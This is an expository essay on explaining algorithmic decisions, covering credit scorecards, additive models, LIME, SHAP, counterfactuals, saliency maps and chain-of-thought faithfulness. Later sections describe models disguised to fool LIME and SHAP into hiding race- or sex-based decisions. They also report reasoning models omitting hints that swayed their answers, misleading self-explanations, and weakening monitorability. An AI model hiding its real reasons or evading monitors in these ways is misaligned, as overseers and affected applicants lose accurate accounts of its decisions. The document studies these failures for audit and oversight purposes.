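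The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if the real reason was something else, such as the applicant's purchases. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so relying on circulars for compliance would be unwise. The duty to give reasons does not depend on them, because the Act, Regulation B and its commentary make no exception for complex models.

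Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering AI in lending, hiring, housing and other important decisions. It would have required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how much the AI system contributed, and to offer an appeal. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027.

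### Reading reasons off a scorecard

Lenders used points-based scorecards long before neural networks, and reasons are easy to read from them. The small credit formula becomes a scorecard if the bank sorts each input into bands and gives one point for every 0.1 by which a band lowers z compared with the worst band:

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Share of income going to debts | under 15%: 13; 15 to 29%: 7; 30% or more: 0 |
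| Missed payments in two years | none: 16; one: 8; two or more: 0 |
| Years in current job | six or more: 7; two to five: 3; under two: 0 |

The best possible total is 36, where z is −3.5. The pass mark is 15, where z is −1.4 and the estimated risk is 19.8 per cent. The applicant with 35 per cent of income going to debts, one missed payment and four years in the job gets 0 + 8 + 3 = 11 points and is refused. The estimated risk is now 27 per cent instead of 23, because everyone in the same band gets the same points.

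The officer can see without a computer what would have changed the result. The total would have been 18 with debts below 30 per cent of income, 19 with a clean payment record, and exactly 15 with six years in the job.

Choosing the *principal* reason is less straightforward. The commentary on Regulation B accepts two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. With invented averages, the comparison might look like this:

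| | Debts | Missed payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Average of those who just passed | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Average of all applicants | 5 | 14 | 4 |

The first method makes debts the main reason for the refusal, with a shortfall of 4 points against 1 for the missed payment. The second makes the missed payment the main reason, with a shortfall of 6 points against 5 for debts. The lender may use either method, so the main reason for a refusal depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with, even when everyone can see the whole model.

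### Curves instead of points

A scorecard treats debts of 16 and 29 per cent alike. A generalised additive model replaces the bands with curves:

z = c + f₁(d) + f₂(m) + f₃(y)

The computer learns each curve from the data. In one common version, the explainable boosting machine, every curve starts flat. The computer cycles through the inputs thousands of times, adjusting one curve at a time slightly to reduce the errors that remain. The effect of debts can then rise steeply at 40 per cent and level off at 60, which an engineer can see in a graph. Since the model only adds up the curves, each graph shows everything its input contributes. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as debts and years in the job, which an engineer can display as a coloured grid.

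Researchers in the 1990s compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network did best, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, the type of formula in the credit example. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data showed this pattern because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, and they decided against using it on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned.

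In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues used pneumonia data to train an additive model, which sums separate terms for individual variables and pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. The asthma effect appeared as a separate term that doctors could question and an engineer could correct.

### Rudin's argument

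The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation which matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the person affected cannot tell which ones.

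This argument works well against explanations that claim to summarise a whole model, but less well against explanations of a single decision. "We would have approved the loan without the missed payment" can be exactly true of one applicant without describing the rest of the model, and the CJEU suggested that such a statement may be sufficient.

Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate on tables of meaningful facts. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and which may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules are short enough for anyone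 to see that they use age and sex, though whether a court should use them in this way is a separate question.

She offers a reason to expect such results. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This does not prove that a simple model exists for a given bank's data, so the bank would have to look for one.

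Measurements on tabular data mostly support her. In Microsoft researchers' own tests, their explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.928 on census income data, compared with 0.927 for boosted trees (a leading opaque method) and 0.907 for logistic regression. Developers tend to choose tests that suit their product, but Sven Kruschel and colleagues also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when they compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets.

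Opaque methods have since improved. In 2025 TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat carefully tuned boosted trees on small datasets, so older comparisons may understate the accuracy gap between simple and opaque models. Even a small gap can be expensive. If a bank makes 100,000 loans a year and using a simpler model raises the default rate by 0.1 percentage points, it has 100 more defaults. At a loss of €5,000 each, they cost the bank €500,000 a year.

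Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require developers to report the accuracy of the interpretable models they tried. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR contains such a rule. However, Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and a provider that never tried a scorecard would struggle to show that only an opaque model was good enough.

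### Where simple models run into trouble

Correlated inputs can make a readable model misleading. Suppose everyone in the bank's records has spent as many years at their address (b) as in their job (a). The terms −0.1a, −0.1b and −0.3a + 0.2b then give identical scores for every recorded borrower. But under the first, estimated risk falls with years in the job, under the second it falls with years at the address, and the third implies that staying longer at one address makes people riskier. For a new applicant with ten years in the job who has just moved house, the three terms contribute −1, 0 and −3 to z.

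Two real inputs rarely match exactly, but Chun-Hao Chang, Caruana and colleagues found in 2021 that different additive models with similar accuracy can show different patterns in the same data. Rudin's observation that many models fit equally well therefore both supports and weakens her case for simple models. A simple model is easier to find, but the reasons a refused applicant receives may depend on which model the bank happened to pick. The bank can drop one of two closely related inputs, or check whether its stated reasons stay the same when it retrains the model.

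Size also limits how well people can understand a simple model. An additive model with 50 inputs has 50 curves and up to 1,225 possible pair terms, too many graphs for anyone to keep in mind. Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision, and these may still be easy to extract from a large additive model. The model is less useful to an overseer who has to understand the system's limits under Article 14. It takes experiments to find out whether people make better decisions with a model they can read.

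Images and text are the hardest case, because one pixel or word means little alone. A curve showing how the brightness of pixel 4,017 affects the probability of a tumour would be useless to a doctor. Rudin and her colleagues designed an image model that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, so it can explain why it named a bird species by showing a similar beak. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. But the network learns what counts as similar, and Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can match patches that look nothing alike to a person. A bank can replace its credit network with a scorecard and probably lose little accuracy, but a hospital that wants a model to read scans has no comparable substitute and needs some other way to explain what the network did.

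## Explaining the predictions of opaque models

A hospital that needs a neural network to read scans, or a bank that finds one more accurate than a scorecard, can use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of each output. The common methods describe the network's behaviour for one patient or applicant rather than the whole network. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network computed, which is hard to check when nobody can follow the computation.

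### A simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a formula that people can read. For an applicant to whom the bank's network gives a 23 per cent risk of default, it works roughly like this:

1. A program makes several thousand copies of the application and randomly changes the figures in each.
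2. It gets the network's estimate for every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real application and σ is a width that the user picks.
4. It fits a linear formula with only a few inputs to the network's estimates, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

The parameters of this formula are the explanation, and they depend on σ. A copy at distance 3 hardly counts when σ = 1, with a weight of about 0.0001, but its weight rises to 0.37 when σ = 3. Suppose the network's estimate climbs steeply as debts rise from 33 to 37 per cent of income and is flat elsewhere. For an applicant at 35 per cent, debts look decisive if σ is small but minor if it is large.

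For text, LIME deletes words instead of changing figures, and for pictures it greys out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts, 99 per cent of them atheist. This is a good use of LIME because the developers wanted to find the fault and could confirm it in the data.

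The researchers also describe where LIME fails. If a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", no set of patches can explain why. If the model curves sharply even near the input, no linear formula fits it. LIME can measure how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies and show the user the result.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In their method, SHAP, the members are the model's inputs and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and an average one. Input i receives

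φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S ranges over every set of inputs without i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The formula is equivalent to revealing the inputs one at a time, measuring how much the expected prediction changes when i is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

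Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of default when it knows nothing about an applicant, 20 per cent when it knows only the income, 30 per cent when it knows only the debt, and 60 per cent when it knows both. With two inputs there are two orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Debt first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

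Low income alone adds 10 percentage points, and high debt alone adds 20. Having both adds another 20 points, which the formula splits equally between them. Income therefore gets 20 points and debt gets 30, which together account for the rise from 10 to 60 percent.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these values satisfy three conditions. The attributions add up to the whole difference, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof takes the four percentages as given, and they depend on the reference group, or baseline, with which the bank compares the applicant. If income and debt vary independently, the same model gives these results for the same person:

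| Reference group | Average prediction | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10% | 20 points | 30 points |
| Applicants with the same income | 20% | 0 | 40 points |
| Applicants with the same debt | 30% | 30 points | 0 |

Each row adds up to 60 per cent, and all the rows are correct. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the comparison. In the small credit formula, an input's SHAP value for z is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Four years in the job lower z by 0.4 compared with having just started, but raise it by 0.2 compared with an average of six years.

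With 20 inputs, there are over half a million sets S for each input, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of these sets. Common versions leave an input out by replacing it with values from other people's records, as if the inputs were independent. This creates applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

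A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have led to a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a refused loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic. To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program can search for the smallest change to the application that would make the model accept it.

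"As little as possible" requires a measure of distance. In the credit formula, the applicant with the 23 per cent risk would pass with debts of 30 per cent of income instead of 35, or with six years in the job instead of four. Someone has to decide whether five percentage points of debt are a smaller change than two years of work. Wachter and colleagues thought that giving people several counterfactuals was often more helpful than giving them only the closest one.

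The statement also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the applicant reduces debts to 30 per cent of income by taking a better-paid job, the years in the job start again at zero, and the estimated risk rises to 27 per cent.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation tests

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model's prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the model's score. Attackers use the same gradient to make adversarial examples. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at steps between a blank image and the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network. Grad-CAM uses the network's last image-processing layer to mark broader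 regions.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A faithful map should change completely. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. With Integrated Gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the map's original and new signed values had dropped to about zero almost immediately.

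In a second test, researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar pictures. A doctor who sees a tumour outlined in such a picture therefore can't conclude that the network used the tumour to make its prediction.

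A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced clearly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than the first tests suggested, but a hospital would have to test a method on its own kind of images before relying on it.

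### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations of model predictions. Twenty-two of them almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy weighed against the applicant in one explanation and in the applicant's favour in another.

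The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets. For a network that sorts news texts by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method rated most important. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10 per cent of these words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

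Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For an applicant with debts of 15 per cent of income and one missed payment, the gradient of the credit formula ranks debts first (4 against 0.8). Another common method multiplies the gradient by the applicant's figures, which ranks the missed payment first (0.8 against 0.6). Both rankings are correct, but the users did not seem to choose between methods on the basis of what each measures. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues found that in 86 per cent of responses about resolving disagreements, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do.

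*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar explanations of their predictions. Developers can choose how much agreement they want. More agreement would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models rank closely related inputs differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, the bank had several equally good formulas because years in the job and years at the same address are closely related. A faithful ranking of these two inputs can change when the bank retrains its model, while a stable ranking is wrong for at least one of the models. The bank can avoid both problems only by leaving the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The proof takes four lines,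 and a computer has checked it.

The paper's method, DASH, uses an ensemble of models instead of a single one. This can make the ranking more stable, but an explanation drawn from many models may not apply to the model that refused the applicant.

### What an attribution leaves open

Applicants and doctors usually want to know what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

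- The method is complete, which means that its attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously around the person's value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range that the user asks about.
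- The class of possible models is rich enough. For the behaviours in question, it includes models that behave that way within the range and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this condition.

Suppose a model has one input, the share of income that goes to debts. Its average prediction is 10 per cent, and it predicts 30 per cent for an applicant with a debt share of 35 per cent. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, +20 points. One model that fits these figures predicts 28 per cent at a debt share of 33 per cent and 32 per cent at a share of 37 per cent. Another reverses those two predictions and differs elsewhere so that the average is still 10 per cent. The applicant could lower the prediction by slightly reducing the debts under the first model, but by increasing them under the second. Because the attribution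 is +20 points in both cases, the applicant can't use it to work out which model the bank uses.

In statistical terms, any test that uses only the attribution to choose between two such behaviours satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both terms refer to the worst-case models, and tossing a coin does equally well. The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and the plain gradient correctly describes small enough changes. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the networks people train in practice are as difficult as the worst-case ones.

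Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

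More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) intervened on 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's values. In the linear version of the test, the values had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and almost none with their direction. The weights of a simple linear probe correlated better with direction, at 0.41.

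Changing the input and running the model again is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it would take to find out whether a model responds to a 5 per cent change in ten inputs, assuming a limit on how fast its output can change. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of sensitive models without any false alarms. A laptop can do this in about a second for a network as small as the bank's. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the same guarantee is not feasible for a whole scan.

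### Models built to deceive the explainer

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2019) exploits the unrealistic copies of applicants' records that these methods create. Its models base every decision on race or sex when the input looks like a real person's record, but switch to a harmless rule when it looks like one of the copies. LIME and SHAP learn mostly from the copies, so their explanations describe the harmless rule.

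In tests on records of criminal defendants, the model's decisions were based on race alone, but LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up input as the most important in every case. SHAP failed to identify race as the main reason in 84 per cent of cases. On German credit data, where the model's decisions were based on sex, LIME was wrong in 91 per cent of cases and SHAP in 85 per cent. The models disguised to hide their bias from SHAP reproduced only 75 to 91 per cent of the biased decisions, depending on the dataset.

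Researchers have since proposed repairs, including *SHLIME* (2025) and *Rule of Thumb* (2026). In one *Rule of Thumb* test on a disguised model, SHAP ranked race first in 4 per cent of explanations, while the new method did so in 90.5 per cent. As with defences against adversarial examples, the harder test is a model whose designer knows about the new method and tries to evade it.

Repairs to post-hoc explanation methods are unlikely to solve this problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites proofs that a company can make an unfair model look fair as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. With Slack and colleagues' models, an auditor could have used a much simpler check and seen the bias immediately by comparing the models' decisions for real people of different races.

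### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between two situations. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't use against it. Because the bank also produces the explanation, it can mislead the applicant even without trickery.

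They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision against which anyone could check the bank's version. The bank can therefore choose among many defensible explanations, in four ways:

- It picks the method. Four methods gave clearly different explanations for the same person and the same model.
- It picks the settings, such as LIME's width or the distance measure for counterfactuals.
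- It picks the reference data, which can shift almost all the importance from one input to another.
- It picks the model. Two models for predicting the course of diabetes agreed on 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even when their predictions matched.

Counterfactuals leave just as much choice. For a common type of model trained on German credit data, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows how a bank could use this freedom. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. She would have got it if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she were 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The first alternative changes two facts and the second changes three, so a bank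 that prefers the fewest changes should tell her about the first. If it would rather not mention her sex, it can claim to prefer the shortest distance on a standard scale and tell her about the second, which is at 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the first.

Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking of counterfactual explanations is very hard to detect, even for an auditor with full access to the explanation procedure. On the usual measures of quality, the effect of cherry-picking was often smaller than the ordinary variation between counterfactuals.

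Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can check the bank's explanations does not need them. Checking whether an explanation fits the model requires sending the model test cases, and with that access the examiner can test for discrimination directly.

### How far the argument reaches under the law

Bordt and colleagues wrote about a draft of the AI Act, but their argument also applies to the final text. It is weakest for human oversight under Article 14, because a bank normally wants its loan officers to notice errors. A company that sells the system to the bank has more mixed motives, since it also wants its product to look sensible.

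The argument is strongest when an applicant who was refused credit asks for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act or the GDPR. The CJEU's judgment in the Dun & Bradstreet case rules out invented reasons but gives less protection against selective explanations. If the bank gives SHAP values relative to applicants with the same income, the applicant will learn nothing about the role of income, even if every value is correct.

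One response is to take the choice away from the bank by fixing the method, settings, reference group and tie-breaking rule in a technical standard, or at least in a public commitment the bank makes before its first decision. Hinns and colleagues recommend such constraints over trying to detect manipulation afterwards. But the bank would still choose the model, and could search for one that gets favourable explanations from the prescribed method. Knowing the method in advance also makes it easier to disguise a model in the way Slack and colleagues describe. Fixed rules therefore work best against companies that explain selectively but don't tamper with their models.

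Audits with access to the model deal with deliberate deception much better. An examiner can take thousands of real applications, change only the sex, and count how many decisions change. This test misses a model that infers sex from occupation or shopping habits, so the examiner also has to compare results between groups. Bordt and colleagues concede that it is unclear how many legal questions examiners can answer with such tests, and that a thorough examination takes a lot of staff and money. Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, to source code. Neither the tests nor this access gives a rejected applicant a reason for the refusal.

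Counterfactuals are better suited to that purpose because their claims are narrower. The statement that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been 30 per cent of income is true or false of a given model, and the bank can check it by running the model once. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't prevent this, since the bank tests the changed input directly. The statement doesn't have to identify the only reason for the refusal or the most important one. However, it may stop being true if the bank replaces its model. Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one credit model also worked for another, so an applicant who reduces their debts as advised may still be refused. The bank could promise to honour its statement for a fixed period, such as a year.

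The remaining weakness is that the bank decides which counterfactuals to disclose. The law could let the applicant choose them instead. A woman who suspects discrimination could then submit her own application with the sex changed and see the result, and the bank could not show her only how a higher income would have changed the decision. Perhaps five such queries per refusal would settle most people's doubts, and limiting applicants to that number would make it slow to copy a large network by querying it.

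## Explaining what language models do

Suppose the bank replaces its small credit network with a large language model. The model reads the applicant's whole file, including payslips, bank statements and a letter explaining the missed payment, and writes a paragraph that recommends approval or refusal. LIME and Shapley values divide a single output number among a fixed list of inputs, but this system has no single output number and no fixed list of inputs.

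Words are the obvious inputs to use in an explanation, but a word means little by itself. In "I have never missed a payment", deleting "never" reverses the meaning and deleting "missed" leaves nonsense, so the model's responses to such altered letters reveal little about how it processed the original. Choosing which output to explain is just as difficult. Explaining the probability of every output word takes 300,000 attributions for a file of 2,000 words and a recommendation of 150. Explaining the probability of the whole recommendation mixes the decision with its phrasing, because the model could have recommended refusal in many other words.

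An engineer can get around this by restricting the model's answer to "yes" or "no" and treating each paragraph of the file as one input. The older methods then work, with their usual weaknesses, but the applicant may learn only that the third paragraph counted for 20 points. Researchers have therefore turned to the explanations a model generates for its answers and to the calculations inside the network.

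### Written reasoning and planted hints

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the model can use the text to store a subtotal, for example. But it also performs billions of operations per token that do not appear in the text. The written steps may be essential to the answer, or they may justify an answer that the model would have given anyway. Many researchers still treat the steps as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found this in 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it examined.

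The usual test of whether written reasoning is faithful works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the tester concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

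In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models acknowledged hints that had influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When training had rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of cases.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models whose parameters are public. Hints written into the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and was only weakly related to model size. Models acknowledged a hint from stolen exam answers 79.4 per cent of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5 per cent of the time.

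These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. The service that ran the model may also have updated it. When the same answers were judged by a second method, which accepted certain key phrases as sufficient, the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent and the rate for the professor's hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent.

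Applicants would normally see only the final answer, which is much less informative. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can describe everything a network computes. In some models, more than half of the texts judged unfaithful were faithful by other measures. The distinction is sound but would not help a bank much, because Article 86 of the AI Act requires it to explain the main elements of a decision. An explanation that omits one of them falls short even if every sentence in it is true.

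### Explanations that help predict a model

Planted hints have become less useful because newer models seldom follow them. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this admission and proposes a test that does not depend on tricking the model. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will treat similar cases.

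They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, most of them about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign, and explain each one. A second model, the predictor, then saw a similar case with at most two facts changed and guessed the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

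If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. In the study, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the predictor made about a third fewer errors with the best models' explanations.

Most of this benefit did not come from the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude 4.5 models, it fell from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings, but a refused applicant would learn nearly as much from another model's plausible guess.

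Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. For the commercial models listed, the rate was 5.8 to 8.8 per cent. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Such cases seem to be a minority. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing the level of education did. The models apparently had more trouble describing how they used complicated facts than disclosing bias.

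### Reasoning as evidence for a monitor

Written reasoning can be too unreliable to explain a single decision and still reveal a pattern across many. Suppose an improper factor influences 200 refusals, and the model's reasoning mentions it in 70 per cent of them. An auditor who reads all the reasoning would find the factor about 140 times, although 60 applicants would receive an explanation that omits it. If the reasoning mentioned it only 2 per cent of the time, the auditor should still find it about four times. The auditor would find nothing only if the reasoning never mentioned the factor or nobody recognised it.

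*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, compares the written steps to a scratchpad that models need for tasks with a lot of planning or memory. METR's experiments suggest that the scratchpad contains enough for developers to monitor models in practice. As *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* points out, a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so the planted-hint tests may reveal little about harder tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

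A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in software. The graders saw the code, the other model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. For one of the analysed models, their grades matched those of human experts 42 per cent of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched the experts 53 per cent of the time. Across three models, the graders marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

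Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, problems that take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that take about 6 minutes. Models that once had to write out their reasoning to assess a credit file may soon be able to do so without writing any.

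### Splitting a network's activity into features

Researchers can examine the network itself instead of relying on what the model writes. This is difficult because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing each concept with its own combination of units.

In a toy example, a network with two units represents three concepts, with "payment" as (1, 0), "job" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "address" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit reacts to all three, so its value alone does not identify any of them. But an engineer who knows the three directions can multiply the units' values by each direction, add up the products and set negative totals to zero. For a text about a job, this gives 0 for payment, 1 for job and 0 for address. The method works only if few concepts are active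 at once. If all three are active, the values cancel out to (0, 0) and none of the concepts can be detected.

In a real model nobody knows the directions, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. For a list x of the values inside the model, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = sum over i of fᵢ × dᵢ

Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the features' directions dᵢ. Training adjusts w, b and d to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the fᵢ). The first term makes the reconstruction more accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. A researcher or another model then interprets and names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The reconstruction always misses part of the original activity.

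### Following features to an answer

Circuit tracing is meant to show how a model combined its active features, which a list of those features does not show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for many of the model's units. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. This produced a graph of how the stand-in reached its answer, and they then checked the graph on the real model.

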